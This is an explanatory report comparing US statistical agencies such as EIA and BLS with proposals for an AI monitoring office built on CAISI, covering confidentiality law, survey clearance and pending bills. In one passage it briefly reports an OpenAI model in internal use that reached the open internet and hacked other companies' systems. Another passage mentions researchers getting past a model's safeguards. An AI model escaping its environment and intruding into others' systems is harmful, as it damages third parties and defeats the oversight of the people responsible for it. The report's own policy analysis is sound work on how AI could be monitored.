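# The Energy Information Administration and other statistical agencies as models for an AI monitoring office

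## What a statistical agency does and why one is proposed for AI

A statistical agency is a government body whose main job is to collect, analyse and publish data, not to regulate or enforce. In the United States the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the unemployment rate and the consumer price index, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes figures on oil stocks, electricity output and energy prices. The main purpose of such an agency is to give people on both sides of an argument the same official numbers to start from, as these two have done for decades in arguments about jobs and energy.

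Artificial intelligence has no equivalent agency. A government that wants to know how much computing power went into the newest models, or how many AI chips are running on its territory, relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and what outside researchers can work out. Several proposals call for an AI monitoring office, an official body that would regularly measure and report on AI development or use, with legal protections like those of EIA and BLS.

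### The missing numbers

| Quantity | What a regular series would show | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that went into training new models, by quarter | Developers, when they choose to; otherwise estimates by research groups such as Epoch AI |
| Chips in use | Number and type of AI chips running, by owner and region | Chipmakers' sales reports and outside estimates |
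| Spending | Money going into AI research, chips and data centres | Company accounts, which seldom separate AI from other business |
| Capabilities | Scores of the best models on fixed tests, year after year | Developers' own test reports, academic benchmarks, independent and government testers |
| Adoption | Share of businesses and workers using AI, and for what | The US Census Bureau, private pollsters, developers' user counts |
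| Incidents | Harms and near misses, counted by one definition | Chiefly press reports that non-profit groups collect, and developers' disclosures |

Official statistics cover adoption more fully than other aspects of AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects answers every two weeks and has included AI questions since 2023. Former US chief statistician Nancy Potok noted in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2024) that the survey takes a company about 17 minutes to complete. Its brevity helps the response rate but limits detail. Potok added that, as of 2023, the statistical agencies had received no money specifically for standard ways to measure AI's effects on work and the economy.

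For most other quantities, a government relies more on interested parties. Ray Perrault, who helped create Stanford University's AI Index, a compilation of AI data, described the problem in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). People who want more public funding have a reason to pick numbers that show underinvestment, and others can pick numbers that show plenty. Perrault added that it is hard to decide what counts as AI. It accounts for a fairly small share of the cost of a self-driving car, so a total for "AI investment" could include the whole car or almost none of it. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared the field to a car industry without horsepower as a standard unit, in which one company advertises "foxpower" and another "flypower". Much of a statistical agency's work is tedious, such as setting one definition and making every company report against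 it. Benchmarks have multiplied since 2020, but no US body has the job of doing this for AI developers.

### How it differs from other public bodies

Four kinds of public body would each examine large AI training runs differently. A statistical agency would measure how much training compute all US developers used last quarter and compare it with a year earlier. A regulator would check whether a particular developer had met its legal duties before starting a run, and could penalise it if it had not. A model-testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would test whether the finished model could, for instance, help a novice break into a computer network. A technology assessment office, such as the Office of Technology Assessment that served Congress until 1995, would study how a further tenfold rise in training compute would affect electricity demand and jobs, and what lawmakers could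 do about it.

Some of this work overlaps in practice, and EIA, for example, publishes projections as well as counts. But U.S. law separates statistics from regulation. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title defines a statistical agency or unit as a part of the executive branch that mainly gathers, processes or analyses information for statistical purposes, and that the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has designated as such. A statistical purpose means describing or estimating the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of identifiable data, including regulation, law enforcement and anything else that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits.

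Under this definition, an AI company could answer frankly, because its answers could not be used to fine it. But a table that names each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) and gives its training compute would not count as a statistic, and a government worried about safety may want exactly that table.

### The agencies and their parent departments

The United States has no central statistics office. *The Federal Statistical System* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes more than 100 agencies, units and programmes, including 13 "principal statistical agencies" whose guiding mission is to produce statistics. The Office of Management and Budget's list of recognised bodies has 16 entries because it adds three smaller units. *Modernizing the Federal Statistical System* (2025), a discussion draft from the American Statistical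 Association, described two of those three as effectively defunct.

Eleven of the 13 agencies are in cabinet departments. For example, BLS is in Labor, EIA is in Energy, and the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are in Commerce. They vary widely in size. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,683 employees at the Census Bureau and 1,846 at BLS, compared with the equivalent of 246 full-time staff at EIA and 48 at the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

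The chief statistician of the United States, who works in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), coordinates the federal statistical system. Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official whom President Trump had also nominated to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has held the post since January 2026 or a little earlier, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Stuart Levenbach, Trump's CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026).

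Nearly every statistical agency answers to a secretary with policies to defend, and their coordinator works for the president. An AI office inside a department that also promotes the AI industry would start with the same tension. Reformers have long objected to the scattered structure, mostly because they consider it inefficient. According to the American Statistical Association's draft, there have been at least nine federal commissions on the subject since 1903, and four of the last six presidents proposed merging some of the agencies. Congress has never done so, though the current administration has proposed moving BLS to Commerce.

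### CIPSEA and the confidentiality pledge

Three general laws shape what these agencies can do, and all three would apply to an AI office officially recognized as a statistical agency.

Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002 and re-enacted it in expanded form in 2018. Once an agency pledges to a respondent that it will use the answers only for statistics, the law binds its officers, employees and agents to that pledge. They may not disclose the data in identifiable form for any other use unless the respondent gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves. The ban also covers releases under freedom-of-information law. An insider who knowingly and wilfully discloses such data commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

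Congress did this because it found that statistics become less accurate and less complete when people trust confidentiality pledges less. This probably applies even more strongly to AI, because a frontier developer has more to lose from a leak than most respondents do.

The protection has gaps. It covers only data that an agency collects under the pledge. Where another law allows, a statistical agency may also collect data for nonstatistical uses, provided it keeps that data distinct and warns the public beforehand. Congress keeps its U.S. Code authority to obtain data for a statistical purpose. The criminal penalty applies only to insiders, so an outsider who works out one company's figure from a published table commits no offence under CIPSEA. The American Statistical Association's draft suggests changing this. The risk of someone working out a company's figure grows as the number of companies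 behind a total shrinks, and there are very few frontier developers.

CIPSEA also does not require anyone to answer a survey. An agency needs authority from another statute to make a survey mandatory.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act and the wait before a survey

Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980, partly out of concern that federal forms took up too much of the public's time. An agency generally needs OMB's approval before asking the same questions of ten or more people or organisations outside the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) explains that this requirement applies even when answering is voluntary.

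Clearance has five steps:

1. The agency drafts the questions and estimates how many hours they will cost respondents.
2. It publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and takes public comments for 60 days.
3. It considers the comments and revises the survey.
4. It publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment, and sends the full package to OMB at the same time.
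5. OMB reviews the package, normally within 60 days, and decides.

Most agencies expect the whole process to take six to nine months, according to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*. The first comment period and a full-length OMB review take about four of those months, and drafting, revision and internal approval take the rest. Approval lasts at most three years. If an agency skips the process, its survey will lack a valid OMB control number, and nobody can be penalised for ignoring it.

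OMB can approve some surveys faster. It can waive the comment periods in an emergency, and it can approve a general plan for a group of low-burden voluntary surveys, after which each survey needs only a brief review. The ten-respondent threshold probably wouldn't exempt a survey of frontier developers from review, even though the United States may have fewer than ten of them, because OMB's rules presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry go to ten or more respondents.

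### The Evidence Act and the Trust Regulation

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, re-enacted CIPSEA and required every statistical agency to produce relevant and timely information, be credible and accurate, be objective, and protect the trust of the people and companies that supply data. The U.S. Code also requires the head of every federal agency to "enable, support, and facilitate" this work.

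The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), commonly called the Trust Regulation, turned those broad words into specific instructions that took effect on 10 December 2024. Under the regulation, a statistical agency decides what to publish, when and by what methods, and it alone decides who may see its confidential data. Its parent department must let it publish without anyone outside the agency clearing the content. The department must also let it answer questions from journalists and members of Congress about its statistics without vetting the replies, unless the questions concern policy, budgets, management or litigation. Finally, the department must submit a separate budget request for the agency.

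Enforcement is the weak part of the rule. Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, must review compliance at least every three years, but the first reviews cannot begin before 10 December 2026. The chief statistician then publishes their recommendations. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* (Wogan, 2025) describes a November 2025 event at which Potok asked what the consequences would be if a department still did not comply, and saw a gap there. By then, OMB had withheld money from the council that is supposed to write the inspectors' procedures. Potok had more faith in data users complaining to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) raised the concern that the agencies have very different budgets and capacities for carrying out the rule. A later administration could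 also rewrite the rule without new legislation, because it is only a regulation, though Potok knew of no attempt to do so as of that November.

### Four meanings of independence

Calling a statistical agency independent can mean that it controls the content of its findings, that it decides when to publish them, that its head has a secure job, or that its budget is secure. An agency can have any of these without the others.

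Most people probably take an agency's independence to mean control of content, so that nobody outside the agency can alter or veto a finding. The Trust Regulation gives every recognised agency this control. EIA also has it by statute, which is why the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* rates EIA's professional autonomy the strongest of the 13. A department can still influence the findings indirectly, through the methods. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to their figures to protect respondents' identities, though they may still publish coarser figures or withhold them. Pierson and colleagues argue that the order seems to directly undermine the Trust Regulation, which leaves such choices to the agencies.

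Even accurate figures can do harm if an official delays them until after a vote or leaks them to an investor early, so statistical agencies must follow rules on timing. Each agency must publish its regular release dates for the coming calendar year before the year starts, explain any change, and, with narrow exceptions, release the figures to everyone at the same time. Officials in the parent department may not comment on the figures before release. An AI office would need rules at least this strict because figures on AI chips or spending could easily move share prices.

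None of the three general laws limits the grounds for dismissing an agency's head. In its June 2025 draft, the American Statistical Association warned of signs that the president could easily fire even heads with fixed terms. Six weeks later Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner. Vacancies also weaken agencies. By Pierson and colleagues' count, only six of the 13 agencies had permanent heads on 1 July 2026. A presidential order in June 2026 also made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss, including some of OMB's statisticians.

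Funding may matter as much as statutory protection. Nine statistical agencies with comparable records lost an average of 19% of their purchasing power between fiscal years 2009 and 2026. EIA lost a third of its staff between 2024 and 2026 despite its statutory protection.

The National Center for Education Statistics fared far worse. Congress appropriated $315 million for it for 2025, but as of spring 2026 the Education Department and OMB had agreed to spend only $154 million of that. In March 2025 the department dismissed all but three of the centre's roughly 100 staff, and by July 2026 the centre had 12. The Trust Regulation was in force throughout, but it does not oblige anyone to provide the money. It gives an agency a separate line in the budget request and, if the agency and its department agree that the money is too little, a written explanation to OMB.

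## Proposals for an official AI monitoring body

### Two early plans

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early plan for official AI monitoring, was published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Whittlestone and Clark argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials learned about it by convening experts, which was slow and irregular. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, a frontier developer he co-founded.

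Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement to detect changes. In one of their examples, an academic project called Gender Shades found in 2018 that commercial facial recognition systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their systems and results soon go out of date.

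They also wanted governments to track which research subfields attract the most papers, how fast benchmark scores rise, and how much computing power, data and money go into new results. Governments could learn more by comparing these measures than by looking at each alone. For example, they could compare progress on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with progress on deliberately harder variants of it to see whether image recognition was becoming more robust or only better at the familiar test.

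To start with, they suggested eight pilot projects, each tied to a policy need:

- Find out which people existing AI datasets leave out, and pay for data to fill the gaps.
- Compare the country's AI research with that of other countries, using publication counts and technical analysis.
- Hold competitions that measure progress in areas such as industrial robots.
- Fund better tests in commercially important fields.
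- Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks, to anticipate changes in jobs.
- Record concrete cases of harm nationwide.
- Monitor AI adoption or spending by sector.
- Monitor who controls the talent, computing power and data that AI development needs.

The last four are close to ordinary statistical work, while most of the others look more like research funding.

Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, government would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Universities and companies could do other work under contract, especially where it needed deeper technical skill. Keeping so much in-house was meant mainly to make results more likely to reach policymakers and to give the state staff who understood the technology. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement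 schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

Reporting would not be compulsory. Governments would examine what any customer could buy and what researchers had published, without privileged access to companies' internal information. Whittlestone and Clark did not propose any legal protection for the findings. They worried instead that a measurement body might be too removed from policymakers and produce figures that nobody used.

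Relying on published research became harder as companies published less. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, its training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset. The institute therefore wanted the UK government to require standardised disclosures from companies, for example on compute, and to obtain commercially sensitive information through voluntary or statutory sharing. It listed five categories to measure: the inputs to AI systems, facts about the models, the steps developers follow, direct results such as user numbers and accidents, and side effects such as energy use and loss of privacy.

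The institute's suggested pilots included a public national record of harms, government data on broad trends in compute use, and a request that frontier developers tell the government when they begin large training runs. Sector regulators would help interpret the figures. For general-purpose models, which are used across many sectors, the institute raised the option of a central AI regulatory function that would monitor developers directly. This function would combine data collection with regulation, which US law keeps separate for statistical agencies.

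Both papers compare AI monitoring to inflation figures, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as thousands of prices distilled into a single estimate. Each takes the statistic as its model, not the agency that produces it. The comparison shows why a regularly published figure is useful, but it does not settle who may publish it or who can dismiss the person in charge of it.

### The American think-tank plans of 2026

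Most of the American plans of 2026 start from an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is an office of about 30 people in NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for national-security risks, compares American and foreign systems, and writes voluntary guidelines. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, credits it with more than 40 evaluations and with agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

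No statute establishes CAISI. The commerce secretary and the White House assign its tasks, and companies take part voluntarily. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 kept to that approach, directing agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood. The paper argues that a small office could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years in advance. Researchers had shown by 2020 that language models improved predictably with more computing power, so anyone who extended the trend could have predicted that data centres would need far more energy. The paper gives Epoch AI,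 a private research group, as an example of such an office.

An official body can watch a trend for years and still misread it. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, repeatedly predicting a levelling-off while the industry grew by about 25% a year. A foresight office would need good judgement as well as good data.

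Salvador and colleagues would put the foresight work in CAISI and give CAISI $50–100 million a year. By their account, it had received only $30 million since 2024, compared with more than $330 million committed to its British counterpart. A "frontier analysis unit" would receive voluntary, confidential reports from AI companies and monitor the adoption of AI in government and in world markets. Every quarter, it would send a report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders. Because the public would not receive the report, it would be closer to an intelligence assessment than to a statistical release.

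One proposal for CAISI seeks to prevent political interference, in particular the risk that a later administration might direct it towards diversity programmes. It calls for a law that fixes CAISI's mission and forbids such work. The law would restrict what CAISI could study, but it wouldn't stop a commerce secretary from changing or withholding a finding.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank concerned with innovation policy, published its plan in August. The occasion was a letter from over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, concluded that policymakers were poorly equipped to judge how fast this automation was advancing. They listed figures that would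 help:

- changes in the number of human research staff and in the use of AI for research
- the computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI, relative to those designed by people
- how often a person reviews or steps into the AI's work, by type of task
- the gap in capability between the models a company uses internally and those it has released

This list is the closest thing in these plans to a questionnaire that a statistical agency might send out, but Fist and colleagues would keep the answers voluntary. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

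They want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, the institute's earlier estimate of the cost of a staff of 184. They care even more about its autonomy, by which they mean a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, the power to place staff inside AI companies, and freedom to sign research and security contracts with those companies. All of this would increase CAISI's reach, but it would not by itself give CAISI the right to publish unwelcome findings.

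Winter and Bullock are more willing to use compulsion. They propose "radical optionality", which means holding off on heavy regulation while building the government's ability to regulate later. They would have companies publish what is safe to publish and report more sensitive information to a federal office. They would also establish CAISI in law, with more money and a broader mandate to test models.

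Compulsory reporting has a precedent. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency economic powers, to collect information privately from frontier developers. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports on matters such as safety-test results and the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed that the information should be handled securely. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it.

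The episode suggests that frontier developers can tolerate a light reporting duty. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate a mandatory survey of compute and spending, which would require them to disclose more and would probably meet more resistance.

Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparing. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to prevent abuse. That is a sensible check on an office that might one day regulate, but it would do little to protect a statistician whose figures embarrassed the White House.

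### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. They sought comments before formally introducing the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft bill that would establish CAISI by law inside the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. CAISI's tasks would include evaluating AI systems and monitoring AI progress. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029 and let CAISI charge fees to large frontier developers and to the outside auditors it would license.

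Some reporting would be compulsory. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed auditor, whose reports would go to CAISI. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI could then count serious incidents under one national definition, which nobody can do now. But these duties concern risks and compliance, and the summary mentions no regular reporting on training compute, chips or spending.

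The table compares the draft with the other plans. If a plan does not say who could overrule the monitoring body, the table lists whoever would be in charge by default.

| Plan | What it would measure | Where it would sit | Is reporting compulsory? | Who could overrule it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | Deployed systems, research progress and its inputs | Existing agencies, a new team or a new department | No | The government running it | No estimate |
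| Ada Lovelace Institute | Inputs, models, development steps, results and side effects | UK central government, with regulators | In part, for example on compute | Ministers | No figure in its summary |
| Salvador and colleagues | AI trends, international competition, adoption | CAISI | No | Commerce secretary | $50–100 million a year |
| Fist and colleagues | Capabilities, automation of AI research, risks | CAISI, with voluntary publication by companies | Only on risk management, incidents and model behaviour | Commerce secretary | At least $84 million a year |
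| Winter and Bullock | Safety tests, security measures, other risk information | A federal office, with CAISI for testing | Yes | Congress and the White House | Almost no upper limit |
| Great American AI Act draft | AI progress, model tests, incidents, audits | CAISI | Yes, on incidents and audits | Commerce secretary | $100 million a year, plus fees |

Obernolte and Trahan do not seem to have introduced the full draft since June, but parts of it have advanced separately. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027–2032. Obernolte, who sponsored it, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment,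 acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure and promised to work on it.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set requirements that vary with the developer's size, including audits and incident reports. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Introduction is the last recorded step for both this bill and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which was introduced in June. The latter would extend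 reporting to unreleased models that prove able to speed up AI research substantially without prompting.

Even if the CAISI bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into that fiscal year.

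Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the bills described here would create a separate AI statistics agency.

### Why the plans build on CAISI

CAISI has the advantage of already existing, while a new body would take time to set up. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, proposes a federally funded research centre, meaning an outside organisation that works for a government sponsor under a long-term arrangement. According to the paper, recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. A new statistical agency would probably take longer, because it would need a law, official recognition and a staff, and then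 Paperwork Reduction Act clearance for its surveys.

The second advantage is technical staff. Most of CAISI's employees are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists. Fist and colleagues add that the Commerce Department already has measurement laboratories, semiconductor experts, export-control officials and analysts of the AI industry. They see this as a reason to make Commerce the government's lead on frontier AI.

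Federal pay limits make it hard for the government to hire AI experts. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhD graduates at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times as much. An outside laboratory could pay more. A small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares a full-sized one to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The Great American AI Act draft would instead let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. A new statistical agency would have the same trouble hiring unless Congress gave it a similar exemption.

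A monitoring body would also need access to the models, because a questionnaire can establish how much compute a company used last quarter but not whether the resulting model would help someone build a biological weapon. Finding that out requires testing the model, preferably before release, and CAISI has agreements that allow this. Unlike a statistical agency bound by a confidentiality pledge, CAISI can also publish results for named models, as it has done for Chinese and American ones.

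This is a good argument for having CAISI test capabilities, but it doesn't apply to much else. A competent survey office could measure training compute, chips in use, spending and business adoption without running a model.

### What CAISI lacks

CAISI is not a recognised statistical agency, so the Trust Regulation does not give it control over what it publishes, and CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge does not cover what companies tell it. Rasser, who supports building on CAISI, reports that many people in AI safety consider it too politicised to be a credible regulator, and he agrees with them about CAISI as it stands. Its remit has changed with the administration, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. The Great American AI Act draft would fix part of the problem by giving CAISI a legal basis, but it would also write the secretary's power of appointment into law.

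On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. According to Rasser, the government acted without independent validation and left no public written record of its reasons. The United States had a model-testing office at the time, but it published no finding that could settle whether the danger was real.

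The same department would receive the confidential reports that most of these plans call for. A company deciding how frankly to answer CAISI must consider that its answer might reach the officials who decide on export licences. Fist and colleagues would strengthen this connection by having CAISI inform export-control policy on AI products. Salvador and colleagues want it to be the industry's "front door" to government and to support a programme for exporting American AI. These are reasonable jobs for some office to do, but an office that does them has a stake in the results of its own measurements.

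Rasser proposes a new statutory agency with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would have fixed, staggered terms, and it would have to issue unclassified findings. Congress would protect its funding, which would come from appropriations instead of industry fees to make it harder for companies to gain influence over it. These protections are the strongest in any of the plans, though the American Statistical Association's warning that presidents can easily dismiss even officials with fixed terms also applies here. The agency would also be a regulator that could review a threat within 72 hours and then order temporary restrictions on a model, so companies would still have reason to be careful about what they tell it.

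Voluntary cooperation is a further weakness, and for statistics it may be the most serious one. A test of one model is useful even if other companies refuse to take part, but a national total depends on consistent reporting. If about five companies account for most frontier training and one stops reporting, the total falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody can compare it with the previous quarter's. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of the information they want. They give the example of an OpenAI model in internal use that reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither California's nor New York's AI transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

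Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that companies now let CAISI test unreleased models, which is more than a survey law could require, and that compulsion might make them less cooperative. The companies' mild response to the 2024 reporting rule is evidence against the second point. Different offices could also run the compulsory surveys and the voluntary testing. The Great American AI Act draft already partly divides the work this way, leaving most data on jobs and AI adoption to BLS and the Census Bureau and putting CAISI in charge of frontier developers. Data on training compute, chips and spending could go to either the statistical agencies or CAISI, and the draft's summary does not name an agency for this data.

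## The Energy Information Administration: origins, independence and power to demand data

EIA grew out of a crisis in which the US government could not determine the size of the country's oil shortage. Federal officials had collected coal figures since about the census of 1830 and electricity figures since the 1930s, but each agency gathered only what its own programmes needed. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020) cites a 1970 study that found eight federal agencies collecting fuel and energy data. Nobody was responsible for combining the data, and few people minded, because energy was rarely a major concern of national policy.

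### The oil shortage of 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States in retaliation for its aid to Israel in the Yom Kippur War. World crude supply fell by about 7%, the average US oil price went from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974, and long lines formed at filling stations. The government seriously considered rationing gasoline. To do that sensibly it needed to know how large the shortage was, but four federal offices gave different estimates, ranging from 1.2 million to more than 3 million barrels a day.

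Those estimates appear in *Actions Needed To Improve Federal Efforts in Collecting, Analyzing, and Reporting*, published in February 1974 by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO had begun the study before the embargo at the request of Senator Henry Jackson. It found that 15 major agencies were circulating 145 energy questionnaires in March 1973, which called for some 11 million responses and took about 3.6 million hours a year to answer. But hardly any of this work was meant to serve energy policy. The largest collector, the Bureau of Mines, was responsible for encouraging mining, and it covered oil, gas and coal because they were among the 90 or so minerals it followed.

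Most figures came out between a month and a year after the period they described. The Bureau of Mines did not publish gasoline production for May, just before the summer driving season, until August. Its latest international oil statistics, issued in March 1973, covered 1971. Agencies also used different definitions. For the end of 1971, the Geological Survey put proved US oil reserves at 45.4 billion barrels and the Bureau of Mines put them at 38.1 billion, because the Survey had counted 7.3 billion barrels of natural gas liquids as oil. The Survey's report did not explain this.

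The companies supplied much of the most important information voluntarily and with little checking. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, was the government's only source on national oil reserves. Even on federal land, which held roughly half of the country's oil and gas, officials mostly relied on the companies that leased it to work out what was there.

The federal officials whom GAO interviewed generally saw no reason to doubt the industry's figures, but much of the public doubted them and believed that the oil companies had contrived the shortage to raise prices. Rumours spread that full tankers were waiting offshore. The government could not convincingly refute such claims because it had almost no independent figures.

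One exception was a Federal Power Commission study of natural gas reserves, published in May 1973. Its teams examined the raw data for 158 of the 6,358 gas fields that the gas industry's association had counted, and estimated reserves in 62 fields that the association had left out. The commission's total was 10% lower than the association's. The gap was noticeable but far from proof of a conspiracy. Geologists and industry representatives told GAO that two competent geologists could differ widely on the same data. A regular independent count would have been useful even if it had mostly confirmed the companies' figures.

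### The hearings of 1974

The chairman of the Senate Interior Committee wrote that officials had based critical energy decisions on incomplete and inaccurate information. His committee and a House subcommittee held hearings early in 1974. On 17 January, Phillip Hughes, an assistant head of GAO, presented its early observations to the House subcommittee (*Statement of Phillip S. Hughes*, 1974). Officials thought they could stretch several existing laws to cover compulsory reporting, but none gave them a specific mandate to collect energy data, and Hughes found these powers "vague and fragmented".

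The oil companies were more willing to accept compulsory reporting than one might expect. In testimony quoted by Lawson and colleagues, an Exxon vice president wanted energy figures to be as credible as the official statistics on employment and the cost of living. A Gulf Oil executive went further, telling the Senate committee that the government should have the power to compel reports on operations and stocks because nothing else would fill the gaps in the data.

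The companies presumably acted partly out of self-interest. An official count of oil can help an industry suspected of hiding it, and a disclosure rule that applies to every company keeps the more open ones from being at a disadvantage. Gulf's offer also covered only operating and inventory figures. When the government later demanded detailed finances, eight large energy companies took it to court.

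The Bureau of Mines analysed its own voluntary reporting system and concluded that cooperation between informed people in industry and technically qualified officials produced better results than many compulsory systems. GAO accepted that the bureau had been fairly successful. But representatives of three major oil companies told GAO that they were reluctant to answer when they could not see why the government needed the data. This let companies choose which questions to answer. They also supplied data on condition that the collecting agency did not pass it on, so an agency that shared the data might not get any more.

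GAO had also visited Canada, where the major American oil companies operated. Canadian law required companies to report production and distribution, the government could check their records, and a single agency with no role in energy policy collected the data. Some of the confidentiality rules had time limits. The government kept offshore data secret for 30 days in known producing fields and for two years in undiscovered ones. Alberta kept data on advanced technology, such as oil sands development, secret for five years. An AI office could set similar time limits, since a developer's training compute from three years ago is probably much less sensitive than last quarter's.

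Three weeks after the House hearing, in a second statement of the same title, Hughes told the Senate committee that he preferred to keep the new data collectors separate from policymaking, administration and even analysis. The closest option to this was a proposed Bureau of Energy Information in the Commerce Department, equal in rank to the Census Bureau. He argued that officials struggling with a fuel crisis would be less likely to influence or neglect the figures if the collectors worked there.

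### Four laws, 1974 to 1977

Congress instead put the data collectors inside the energy agency, then added legal protections over the next three years to make up for it.

The U.S. *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974* created a new agency to manage the crisis and gave its administrator most of the powers to demand data that EIA has today. Anyone engaged in energy supply or "major energy consumption", a phrase broad enough to include today's data centres, had to file whatever reports the administrator prescribed, under oath if necessary. To check the answers, officials could inspect premises, measure and sample fuel stocks, copy records and question people. They could also issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. If a company still refused, a federal court could order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it did not. The administrator also had to keep the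 public informed about the extent and likely length of shortages, and to avoid overburdening small firms.

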